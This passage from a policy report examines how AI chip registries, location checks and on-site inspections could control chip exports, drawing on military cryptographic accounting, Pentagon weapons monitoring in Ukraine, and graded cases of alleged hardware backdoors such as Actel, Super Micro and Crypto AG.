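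Foreign governments can obtain this equipment too, on stricter terms than for an ordinary radio. NSA plays a central role in deciding whether to release it, and the US government usually sells it directly to the other government. The buyer normally has to sign an agreement on how it will protect the equipment. India resisted signing one for years before doing so in 2018, and its first C-130J transport aircraft came without the American encryption equipment.

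The U.S. Army's *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material* (2013) also requires items to travel by the diplomatic courier service if foreign customs or postal officials could otherwise inspect them. AI chips travel as ordinary freight, so a registry would have to work with whatever records shippers and customs brokers already produce.

### What auditors have found

The best recent evidence is the Inspector General's November 2024 evaluation. It found that all seven Department of Defense central offices complied with the rules, and it made no recommendations. The evaluators reviewed policies and interviewed staff at every office. They also observed practice at five sites in South Korea and Hawaii, which covered organizations under three of the seven offices.

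This result is good but narrow, because an office can follow every instruction and still lose equipment. The evaluators collected data on inventories and incidents, but the department treated much of the report as too sensitive to release. The public summary includes no loss rate or staffing figure, so nobody outside the government can calculate the system's cost per device or how often it fails.

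A month later, the same Inspector General published a report with much worse findings, on classified mobile devices. Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024) reports that US European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency had not kept accurate inventories. The two reports covered different equipment and addressed different questions, so they don't prove that cryptographic accounts work better. But the findings on mobile devices make it hard to assume that a large organization with strict security rules will know where its devices are.

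### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, spied for the Soviet Union for about 18 years. For part of that time he was the custodian of cryptographic material at Norfolk, Virginia, so the accounts relied on him. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) puts his earnings at about $1 million. He recruited his brother, his son and a friend, Jerry Whitworth.

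Walker's first delivery included a key list for the KL-47 cipher machine, with the settings that operators would enter the next month. According to USNI News (2014), the Soviets compared the list's format with NSA papers from another spy and concluded that it was genuine.

In January 1968, North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo* and its KW-7, then the most widely used American code machine. The American services knew about the loss, but they had always assumed that a captured machine was useless without the key lists, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Walker was supplying those lists to the Soviets from that same month. NSA later modified the KW-7, and Walker sold the Soviets the new technical manual, according to the history blog Station HYPO.

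Whitworth photographed his material, so the account stayed accurate even though the Soviet Union received copies. A photographed key list goes back in the safe, where the next inventory finds it. When the list expires, two people can destroy it and sign an accurate record of its destruction.

Walker's former wife eventually told the FBI about him. *Decade of the Spy* records that agents arrested him in May 1985 and that a court convicted Whitworth on seven counts of espionage the following year. An inventory was unlikely to expose the two men because nothing was missing.

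The Navy manual now has rules on *two-person integrity*, which prevent anyone from being alone with the most sensitive keys. Those rules would have made Walker's spying harder, although two custodians could still conspire. Keys also expire, so Walker had to keep delivering new lists.

An AI chip's device key is worse in this respect because it may stay the same for the life of the chip, so a thief would need to copy it only once. But a copied device key exposes only one chip, while a copied key list could expose the messages of every unit on a network. Walker is better compared to a chipmaker employee with access to the key-loading system or the firmware-signing key. A registry would still show every chip in its proper place while that employee sold copies of the keys.

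### What a chip registry would record

Most detailed plans for international AI agreements include a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found a registry in seven. The count should arguably be eight, because the remaining plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), proposes a central database of serial numbers, past owners, declared uses, locations and transfers.

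The paper also proposes that certified outsiders audit the facilities with high-risk chips. Software would flag any chip that reported from the wrong region or ran for more hours than its declared project needed. These checks are useful, but they need reports from the chip itself, which a ledger alone does not supply.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes requiring chip producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer to a registry, which auditors could use to find diverted chips and decide who was liable. Each chip would carry a physical identifier from production. The paper rightly argues that a factory for unregistered "ghost chips" near the leading edge would be hard to build, but a legitimate foundry could still make more chips than it reported. The paper also raises privacy concerns and suggests limiting the registry to certain chips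 or volumes. Following the military codes, the registry could track data-center chips by serial number and weaker chips only by quantity.

Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would follow each chip from fabrication to data center to destruction. It describes chip companies as "fully capable" of tracking and reporting transfers. This is convincing for Nvidia or a large cloud company, but much less so for the small resellers through which smuggled chips tend to pass. Nvidia also often reaches final customers through server builders and distributors, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes.

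The military model is most useful for controlling resale. Cryptographic equipment can move only to another numbered account, and the sender needs a receipt. A chip registry could likewise refuse any transfer to an unregistered buyer and hold the seller responsible until the buyer signed for the chips. A shell company could still open an account and sign for the chips, so someone would have to check new account holders before their first purchase.

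In some data centers, repairs would produce far more registry entries than sales. If a server goes back to its builder with one dead chip out of eight, the registry has to record the server's departure, the dead chip's removal, the new chip's serial number and the server's return. If the repair shop reports late, the next inventory will show one missing chip and one unexpected chip. Moves between racks in the same building need no central report, just as the Navy's central office doesn't track unit 1207's move to the radio room.

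Scrapping needs stricter rules than repair, because a dishonest owner could write off a working chip and sell it. The owner could remain liable until an approved recycler had recorded the serial number and destroyed the chip. If chips stayed in service for five years, a stock of 20 million would eventually produce about 4 million of these records a year.

A registry would also be easier to run with fewer holders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes letting owners keep their chips but requiring them to house the chips in monitored facilities. Existing data centers with computing power equal to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s could become monitored facilities if they met the security requirements, while clusters equal to fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limits on selling chips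 directly to small buyers, who would get access through the cloud instead. Both measures would reduce the number of accounts but make small companies and universities depend on a few large data center operators.

### 20.2 million chips

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, using data from Epoch AI. They report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

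The total of about 20 million is probably in *H100-equivalents*, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google has computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines this measure by comparing each chip's peak speed with an H100's, so a million chips that are 2.3 times as fast count as 2.3 million.

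The number of physical chips can differ greatly from the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for 2022 through September 2024 add up to about 9.2 million physical chips but only 5.0 million H100-equivalents. Many newer chips are faster than an H100, which lowers the number of physical chips per H100-equivalent, so the number of physical chips could be above or below 20.2 million. A registry of serial numbers would first have to determine that number.

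"Traced" is also too strong a word, because Epoch estimates each company's share from sales figures, analysts' reports and capital spending rather than following individual chips. Its figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, its totals leave out unsold stock, and its ownership data doesn't cover location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the figures don't explicitly subtract retired chips, though Epoch expects the effect to be small. For location, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a separate Epoch project that had identified facilities housing only 15% of the total.

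Concentrated ownership would make a registry easier to build. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so regulators could register most of it by dealing with these companies first. Most of the work would be in registering the rest, where an unknown owner might have anywhere from ten chips to ten thousand.

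### Counting by chip, server or signed reply

Suppose inspectors had to count 20.2 million physical chips twice a year, as the Navy counts its equipment, at five minutes a chip:

*20.2 million × 2 × 5 minutes = 202 million minutes, or about 3.4 million hours*

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 1,900 person-years annually, or $190 million if each person-year costs $100,000. Even at $10,000 a chip, the hardware would be worth $202 billion, so counting would cost about 0.1% of its value each year. The labor is affordable in principle, but a bigger difficulty is that reading a serial number inside a server may require switching it off and opening it, which could cost the operator more than the inspector's time.

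Counting sealed servers would take much less work. With eight chips in each, there would be about 2.5 million servers, and counting them at the same five minutes each would take roughly 230 person-years. But a serial number on the case doesn't show which chips are inside, so the inspector would need an intact seal or a platform certificate that listed them.

Signed replies would remove nearly all the routine counting. Two replies a year from every chip average about 1.3 a second, a trivial load for a server. People would still have to deal with the chips that didn't answer. If 1% failed to reply in each round and each case took half an hour, this would take about 110 person-years of work each year. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry. The two fit together well because replies can be checked against the registry's list of chips that should answer.

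A count by signed reply would fail in the same ways as location pings, for example when device keys are stolen or chips are in storage. A sensible system would rely on signed replies for most chips, then send people to count the chips that don't reply and a random sample of the rest, though travel to foreign sites would add to the cost.

Even if 99.9% of the registry's entries were correct, 20,200 would be wrong. Most would probably be clerical mistakes, but a smuggler could hide enough chips for a useful cluster among them.

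### Who owns the equipment and who keeps the account

The military's system of accounting for cryptographic equipment is a strong precedent for giving every AI chip a serial number and every site a responsible person. If unit 1207 is lost, a named manager's account has a gap. The Navy's manual warns that breaking its procedures could lead to prosecution under the espionage laws, which gives the manager a strong personal reason to count carefully. An AI registry could require each data center to appoint someone with similar, if milder, liability. For the buyer in Johor, that would work only if Malaysia enforced the rule or the United States could credibly threaten to cut off future sales.

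The comparison is much weaker on ownership. The government owns most of the equipment in its accounts, chooses the account managers and can order inspections of its own buildings. An AI chip belongs to a company, which would also employ the chip's custodian.

Users of encryption equipment also generally want the accounting to work, since a stolen device could expose their own messages. If a unit reports a loss promptly, it and NSA can assess the damage and change the keys. A data-center operator who has secretly sold 500 chips, however, has a strong incentive to report that none are missing. Even an honest report of theft would not stop the stolen chips from running unless they also had a limit on use.

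## What on-site inspection costs

A registry can list a chip in Johor for years after someone has sold it, so someone eventually has to check in person. The United States already inspects two kinds of exports this way. The Pentagon counts sensitive weapons it has sold or given to other governments, and the Commerce Department visits foreign companies that buy controlled commercial goods. The Pentagon's experience in Ukraine is the best public evidence of what happens when inspectors have far more to count than they can reach.

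### Golden Sentry

Golden Sentry is the Pentagon's program for checking how other governments use, store and protect American weapons. Most items get only routine monitoring, which embassy staff usually combine with their other duties. A short list of sensitive items gets enhanced monitoring. According to the Pentagon Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), an item can be listed because it contains sensitive technology, is especially vulnerable to diversion, or could have serious consequences if diverted. The list includes Stinger missiles, Tomahawks, portable night-vision devices and encryption equipment.

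In peacetime, American officials in the buyer's country assess the storage sites and count every listed item by serial number. They must first count an item within 90 days of its arrival, then again every year. An item not counted by its deadline is overdue, but not necessarily missing.

By June 2023, Ukraine had received listed items worth about $1.7 billion. *US Improperly Tracks Nearly $2 Billion in Weapons for Ukraine* (Burrow, 2024) cites a New York Times count of nearly 40,000 items. That averages about $42,000 each, in the same range as the price of an advanced AI chip.

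### The backlog in Ukraine

The State Department ordered most of its embassy staff out of Kyiv on February 12, 2022, and the American military command for Europe suspended enhanced monitoring six days later. Deliveries then rose steeply. American inspectors could count some items at logistics hubs in Poland from July, before the items entered Ukraine. Few inspectors were in Ukraine, and security rules restricted their movements. The Pentagon had no procedure for monitoring weapons in a war zone until December.

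In February 2023, 87% of the listed items were overdue. By June the share had fallen to 60%, and the overdue items were worth just over $1 billion. DoD OIG also examined a statistical sample of 303 items. Between February 2022 and March 2023, American staff counted 15 of them in Ukraine and 47 at the hubs, and Ukrainian forces counted 73.

The evaluators did not investigate whether anyone had diverted weapons, so the $1 billion figure measures missed counts and is not an estimate of theft. Some records were also unreliable. GAO reported in March 2024 that the Pentagon sometimes listed equipment as delivered while it was still in transit.

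A year later the backlog was much smaller. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that by May 2024 only 12% of the listed items were overdue, worth $200 million out of a total of $2.61 billion. It attributed the improvement to Ukrainian self-reporting and better American record-keeping. Ukrainian forces now sent a quarterly inventory by serial number, and the American services began sending serial numbers before each shipment. The second change took some time. In May 2023, officials responsible for one air-to-air missile told the evaluators they had not heard of the requirement, which dated from December 2022.

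Part of the backlog disappeared because Ukraine had probably already fired the missiles. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91% of those. Once Ukraine reported which missiles it had used, American staff could take them off the list. But the self-reports contained mistakes, and 421 items that Ukrainian forces had recorded as lost, destroyed or used later turned up in their own stocks.

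Records were weakest for weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with American permission. The database had no inventory data for 30% of these weapons because the Pentagon and the State Department had never agreed to notify the offices responsible at each end. AI chips pass through resellers in much the same way. CNAS (2025) proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. This would close the gap for sellers who comply.

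Self-reporting worked in Ukraine partly because its government depended on further American deliveries and so had good reason to keep the Pentagon satisfied. A large American cloud company with data centers in Malaysia has a similar incentive to report accurately. A shell company that has already sold its servers does not, and would falsely report that it still had all of them.

### The Commerce Department's end-use checks

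BIS does end-use checks on commercial exports. An officer visits the foreign buyer before the sale to see whether it is a real business, or afterwards to see whether the goods are there. In the early 2020s, BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, with about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and some help from other American staff. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only a fraction can have involved AI chips.

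An American officer has no legal power to enter a building in Malaysia, so a visit needs the company's consent and usually the government's cooperation. In China, checks take place under an understanding that the American and Chinese governments reached in 2004. The Chinese commerce ministry arranges each visit and accompanies the Americans, so it controls the timing and the company gets plenty of warning.

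In October 2022, BIS announced a policy to put pressure on governments that stall checks. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on a list that makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which brings much tighter restrictions. China allowed a number of overdue checks soon after the announcement, and BIS took 25 Chinese organizations off the first list that December. Refusing a visit therefore hurts a company that wants to keep buying from the United States, but a front company set up for a single purchase has little to lose.

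The places that need inspectors most are fairly clear. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. The November 2026 rule requires licences for most exports to these countries. BIS could require buyers to agree in advance to inspections as a condition of those licences, much as the Pentagon writes monitoring into its sales agreements.

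Staff and money are the obvious constraints. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, more than twice the $191 million that Congress provided for 2025. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full amount would be enough, and they also blame outdated technology. Inspectors would get only part of any increase, because the same budget pays for licensing, rule-making and criminal investigations.

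### CSET's cost simulation

CSET's analysts simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what physical inspections and ping-based verification would each cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

An example, with illustrative numbers rather than CSET's, shows why the result is so one-sided. Suppose American companies have exported a million chips to 1,000 sites, with 1,000 chips at each, and smugglers have emptied ten of the sites. If a visit costs $10,000, visiting every site once costs $10 million and finds all 10,000 missing chips, or $1,000 per missing chip.

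IAPS gave $1 million as an upper limit on the cost of the timing method over several years. If that is all charged to a single year and timing detects only half of the diverted chips, each detection costs $200. Inspections would match that only if a visit cost $2,000, which would barely cover an inspector's flight, hotel and wages. Alternatively, the two methods would cost the same per detection if timing missed nine out of ten diverted chips.

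Timing is cheaper mainly because an inspector's costs rise with every site, while a server can time another reply for almost nothing. That difference would remain even if most of the other numbers were far off. Following up alerts adds to the cost of timing. If the alerts led to 100 visits, the total would double to $2 million, or $400 per detection, which is still less than half the cost of visiting every site.

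Other assumptions matter more. The IAPS figure excludes what customers spend on connecting their chips. The comparison also assumes that smugglers can't copy device keys. If they could, timing would miss the diverted chips no matter how little it cost, while an inspector might discover that a small computer was responding in place of a missing data center. Running 10 million scenarios is a good way to test combinations of uncertain numbers, but it can't test an assumption that all the scenarios share.

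Cost per detected chip also leaves out the investigation that follows detection. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion. Investigators need evidence to do that. They can use a late or missing reply to identify which site to look at, and a visit can produce shipping papers, serial numbers and employees who remember which truck came.

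This is a good reason to keep inspections as a supplement, as CSET recommends. In the example, a visit to a random site finds ten missing chips on average, because only one site in 100 is empty. If inspectors instead visited sites flagged by an alert, and one alert in three were right, the average visit would find 333, at a cost of $30 per missing chip. Inspection looks expensive in CSET's comparison largely because inspectors have to search for the empty sites as well as confirm that the chips are missing.

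### Combining timing, video and visits

Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar conclusion by comparing the weaknesses of three methods. Timing misses chips in transit or storage. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and an operator could now generate the footage with AI. On-site inspection is the most convincing, but they consider it too costly for routine use and would reserve it for high-risk exports.

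They suggest using timing checks for everyone and moving to video or a visit when something looks wrong. If 200 chips in Johor stop responding, an auditor could call the operator that afternoon and ask to see particular racks on video. The operator could easily show a burnt-out power unit. If the operator refused the call, or the serial numbers did not match, the auditor would have a much stronger reason to send someone.

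Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters or independent auditors accredited by BIS could make some of the visits instead of BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. Exporters could start soonest, since Nvidia has already promised to check some customer sites after delivery. But an exporter that finds a customer smuggling loses that customer and may attract an investigation. Accredited auditors would have less at stake in any one sale, though they would still need rules about who chooses and pays them.

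### Periodic and short-notice visits

Inspectors and operators also disagree about how much warning a site should get, and the Chip Security Act does not settle the question. Rehman, who notes having no legal background, objects that the House committee's phrase "periodic on-site audits or inventories" does not require random timing, so an operator could prepare the building before auditors arrive. The wording could still change, and Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the Senate's defense authorization bill includes a companion version.

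Rehman is right about what the text guarantees. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled visits with short-notice ones, and under the stricter agreements that many countries have accepted, they can generally request access to a location with 24 hours' notice. The Commerce Department could require a similar mix in its rule, since random visits can still be periodic, but the quoted wording doesn't oblige it to.

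Operators have reasonable objections to surprise visits. Someone has to be there to open the servers, the servers may hold other customers' data, and a foreign government may insist on sending an official. An American inspector who arrives unannounced in Johor, Malaysia, may therefore have to wait to be let in.

The harm from the warning depends on what the operator can do with it. Dummy servers would fail a request for signed replies even if the operator had weeks to install them. Real servers borrowed from a nearby data center are harder to catch because their chips have working keys. The auditor would need to compare the chips' identities with the list of chips sold to that site, or visit both buildings on the same day. Short notice is therefore most useful where sales records are poor.

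The Act is also weak on records. Rehman points out that it would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The Pentagon had a database in Ukraine, and its staff still found serial numbers on Ukrainian inventories that were missing from it. Without any list, an auditor in Johor could count 900 chips without knowing that there should be 1,000.

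### When remote alerts save inspectors' time

Supporters of location checks expect them to make a small inspectorate more effective. AI Frontiers argues that an early signal would allow faster and better-targeted enforcement, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, makes the same argument. Whether the checks help in this way depends mostly on how often they flag compliant chips.

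Take the million exported chips again, and suppose that 1% have gone to smugglers. This is a fairly cautious figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of a world stock of 20 million. Suppose also that the monthly check flags 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

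*diverted chips flagged: 10,000 × 90% = 9,000*

*honest chips flagged: 990,000 × 1% = 9,900*

More than half of the alerts are false, even though the check correctly clears 99% of honest chips. The share of false alerts changes quickly with the check's error rate.

| Honest chips wrongly flagged | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 48% |
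| 0.1% | 990 | 90% |

Inspectors visit buildings, however, so the number of flagged sites matters more than the number of flagged chips. At a 1% error rate, a site with 1,000 honest chips produces about ten false alerts every month. If any alert led to a visit, inspectors would have to visit all 1,000 sites each month, and the remote signal would save them no time. That would mean 12,000 visits a year, about ten times the number of checks BIS has recently managed for all products combined.

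A better rule would wait until at least 50 chips at one site had stopped reporting. Scattered faults would almost never reach that number, but a cut cable could cut off a whole building. If 2% of honest sites lost contact each month for longer than the repair period, they would trigger about 20 alerts, and the ten emptied sites would trigger another ten. Inspectors would make 30 visits a month and find smuggling on a third of them. That is still 360 visits a year, roughly a quarter to a third of the recent total for all goods, so it would help a great deal if a video call could clear most of the cable faults first.

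A patient smuggler could take 30 chips from each of several hundred sites and stay below the limit. Lowering the limit to 25 would catch most of this smuggling and still produce few false alarms from scattered faults. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems keep confirming that the others are still there. That would make it harder to remove a few machines from a group unnoticed.

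The lower limit would work only if operators promptly reported chips that had failed or gone into storage. If 3% of chips failed each year and nobody updated the list, an honest site with 1,000 chips would have 30 silent ones by the end of the year, and inspectors would again have to visit every site.

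## Alleged kill switches and backdoors

An inspector can confirm where a chip is, but not that its circuits are free of hidden functions. Besides kill switches, these include backdoors, which give someone access without the owner's knowledge. Journalists, researchers and officials have alleged both for decades, on evidence ranging from leaked intelligence histories to blog posts.

A claim is *documented* if records or physical evidence support it and someone other than the accuser has confirmed them. It is *disputed* if there is specific evidence or testimony for it and a specific denial, and outsiders can't determine which is right. It is *unsupported* if it rests on speculation or on a source nobody has been able to check. One case can contain several claims with different grades.

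### Syrian radar in 2007

On the night of September 5, 2007, eight Israeli jets crossed Syria and bombed what the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged "very likely" to be a nuclear reactor. Syria's air defenses failed to stop them, and bloggers soon suggested that someone had sabotaged the radar's processors.

In May 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum repeated the theory in an article by Sally Adee. *Are chip makers building electronic trapdoors in key military hardware*, a post by the forum user Analog, quotes the article at length. Adee attributes the Syrian story to blog posts, which claimed that a code sent to the processors had temporarily blocked the radar. She also quotes an anonymous American defense contractor, who said that a "European chip maker" had put a remote kill switch into processors used in French military equipment. The magazine could not confirm the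 contractor's claim, which was not about Syria.

The two stories seem to have merged later. Markoff (2009) wrote in the New York Times article *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* that IEEE Spectrum had cited a European industry source on a possible kill switch in the Syrian radars. Markoff also had his own source, an American semiconductor executive who claimed direct knowledge of the operation and said that Americans had given Israel the technology to disable the radars. Markoff could not verify this, and he does not say that the technology was a chip inside the radar.

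A better explanation requires no altered chip. Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007), in *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess*, cite American analysts and officials who described jamming, intrusion into Syria's air-defense network, and the precision bombing of a radar site near the Turkish border. The whole Syrian radar system then went off the air for a period that included the raid. Those sources were anonymous too, but later Israeli accounts agree with them. After Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018, Melman (2018), in *OUTSIDE THE BOX*, credited electronic jamming, and Israel National News quoted a pilot as saying "We blinded the enemy's screens".

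*Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a summary from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, covers several competing accounts of the mission, none involving a sabotaged chip. The claim that one was used is unsupported, but nobody can rule it out because much about the mission is still secret, as TWZ's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* points out.

It also resembles an April Fool's joke that the trade paper InfoWorld apparently ran in 1991, about an American virus that reached Iraq's air defenses in a printer chip. Techdirt's *The Iraqi Cyber Attack Virus Hoax That Wouldn't Die* (2003) reports that many articles and books later repeated the joke as fact.

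The Pentagon's worries predated the Syrian story, though the story probably added to them. Wolfowitz had called for trusted chips four years before the raid, and the Defense Science Board had warned about foreign-made chips in 2005. The story also did little to change purchasing. Markoff reports that in 2009 only about 2% of the more than $3.5 billion of circuits the Pentagon bought each year came from secure plants run by American companies.

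### The Actel chip

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, tested the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel, which Microsemi had since bought. They chose it for its high security specifications and its wide use in military and industrial equipment. They found an undocumented access path in the silicon, protected by a secret key, and extracted the key. Someone with that key and physical access to the chip could turn off its security, copy the customer's design or permanently damage the chip.

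A draft of the paper became public that May, and news stories claimed that China had put a backdoor into American military chips. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), the security researcher Robert Graham replied that the backdoor was real but that nobody had evidence of Chinese involvement or malice. He also thought the word "military" was misleading, because the military version of the chip differed mainly in the temperatures it could withstand.

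Skorobogatov says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he and Woods never blamed China. The paper did not, but an earlier letter to governments, reproduced on the same page, described the chip as "manufactured in China" and said the work needed more funding. This may explain how the story started.

Microsemi denied that it had designed any feature to get around customers' security. New Electronics reported that the company said its test mode required the customer's passcode and that it could not verify the claims because the researchers had not contacted it. eeNews Europe also quoted the company as saying that it had disabled the test facility in every chip it shipped. According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

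These accounts may be compatible. After reading Microsemi's reply, Errata Security (2012) suggested that the chip had several levels of protection, and that customers may not have known about a default key for one of the higher levels. If so, Microsemi had built a test function, as it said, but outsiders could get in through it, as the researchers said. Actel's marketing is harder to defend, because it claimed that such chips had "inherent resistance" to attacks on customers' designs (quoted by Skorobogatov and Woods).

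The company acknowledges a test interface, so the access path is documented. It is disputed whether anyone meant the path to bypass customers' security, and the claim that a Chinese factory added it is unsupported.

Skorobogatov says that only a new chip design can remove the weakness, and that owners of existing chips can only make an attack slower and more expensive. The Pentagon continued to rely on FPGAs, and Baldwin later defended foreign-made ones. The Actel finding weakens that defense, because the flaw exposed the design that the buyer loads onto the chip.

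### Super Micro's motherboards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that China had tampered with motherboards from Super Micro, the server builder connected to the 2026 dummy-server indictment. Robertson and Riley's *The Big Hack* (2018) reported that the attack had reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple. Two officials said operatives from a Chinese army unit had inserted tiny chips during manufacture, according to the passage quoted in Red Teams' *The Big Hack*.

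Super Micro, Apple and Amazon called for Bloomberg to retract the article, and American officials disputed it. *The Long Hack* (Tsai, 2021) quotes a later passage in which Bloomberg acknowledged this. According to Neatoware, a computer retailer's site, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found no reason to doubt the denials. In December 2018, Super Micro told customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

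Bloomberg did not retract the story. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, instead described three incidents:

- In 2010, the Pentagon found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handled startup.
- In 2014, Intel found that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
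- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip containing backdoor code in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the 2015 incident involves an added chip. Hackers could have carried out the 2014 attack even if every factory had been secure, so evidence for one incident has little bearing on the others.

The new report relied more on witnesses than on physical evidence. According to the extract in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021), 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials said that Super Micro's products had been under federal scrutiny for years. In an investigation that began around 2012, FBI agents obtained warrants to monitor a small group of Super Micro workers. Schneier, a well-known security expert, presented the allegations as fact. Hackett was much more sceptical in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel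 only raises more questions* (2021). Warrants show that a court thought the suspicion serious enough to justify monitoring, but they don't show that agents found an altered board. Super Micro says that nobody told it about any of this.

Testimony from 14 former officials makes the claims disputed rather than unsupported. But the claim that a chip was added is hard to believe without a specimen. A motherboard is far easier to inspect than a processor, because someone with the layout drawing can look for a part that should not be there. If almost 30 companies received altered boards, it is surprising that nobody has publicly produced one in eight years. Defenders of the story could answer that the boards are classified, or that only a few boards at each company had the chip.

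The reports had some effect on purchasing and production. Super Micro reportedly asked suppliers in 2019 to move work out of China to reassure American customers. It remains one of the main builders of AI servers.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In February 2020, the Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed that intelligence agencies had secretly owned it (Miller 2020, *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries*). According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each held half the shares from June 1970, and the CIA held them all from June 1994. The agencies had the machines' encryption weakened so that they could read the messages.

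Associated Press (2020) reported that more than 120 countries used the machines, though the Soviet Union and China never did. The CIA's own history claims that roughly 40% of the foreign communications American codebreakers processed in the 1980s came from the machines.

The main evidence is the 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, treats both as genuine. The Post read all the documents, but its source allowed it to publish only excerpts, according to emptywheel's *The Geostrategic and Historic Implications of Crypto* (2020).

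The Intel Today blog post *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History* (2020) suggests that the MINERVA history may be a forgery. It objects that other media could not see the documents, that the history's title is odd English, and that the text confuses "ensure" with "insure". Limited access is a fair complaint, but a spelling mistake is weak evidence of forgery.

Evidence beyond the leak also supports the case. NSA papers released several years earlier revealed an informal agreement with Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation and benefited from it. Both the secret ownership and the weakened machines are therefore documented.

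Markoff noted in 2009 that the European press had widely reported an NSA backdoor in the machines during the 1980s. Anyone grading the evidence in 2009 would probably have called that claim disputed, but it turned out to be largely right. This is a good reason not to treat the Super Micro claims as false just because they are disputed.

Switzerland responded by opening an investigation and revoking the export licence of Crypto International, a successor company.

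### What would change the grades

The evidence that would settle each claim is fairly specific, and most of it would come from design records or a physical specimen.

| Claim | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A chip built to fail disabled Syria's radars | Unsupported | A recovered processor with the extra circuit, or an Israeli or American record that identifies it |
| The Actel chip had an undocumented access path | Documented | Proof that the manuals had described it all along |
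| Actel meant the path to bypass customers' security | Disputed | Internal records that explain its purpose |
| A Chinese factory added the path | Unsupported | Original design files that lack the circuit |
| Startup code on Pentagon servers sent data to China | Disputed | The Pentagon's technical report, or a copy of the code |
| Chinese operatives added chips to Super Micro boards | Disputed | An altered board with a reliable custody record, or FBI findings that clear the boards |
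| The CIA and BND owned Crypto AG and weakened its machines | Documented | Company or agency records that contradict the leaked histories |

### Ownership, design and factories

The only documented sabotage in these cases came from a supplier's owners, who controlled the design. The Actel path, whatever its purpose, also seems to have come from the design. None of the cases is a confirmed example of a factory secretly adding a circuit.

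A spy agency that owns the supplier can weaken every product, correct its mistakes in the next model and continue for decades. A saboteur at a factory, however, has to work within someone else's design. Graham considers it extremely hard for a factory to add a complex function, but much easier to re-enable something the designer meant to disable.

Equipment can also be tampered with on the way to the customer. A former federal prosecutor told Markoff that in the early 1980s the Justice Department altered a computer bound for Russia through Canada so that someone could disable it remotely. That account comes from an anonymous source, but NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe staff intercepting network equipment in transit and fitting it with surveillance devices. Checking the foundry would not catch either kind of tampering.

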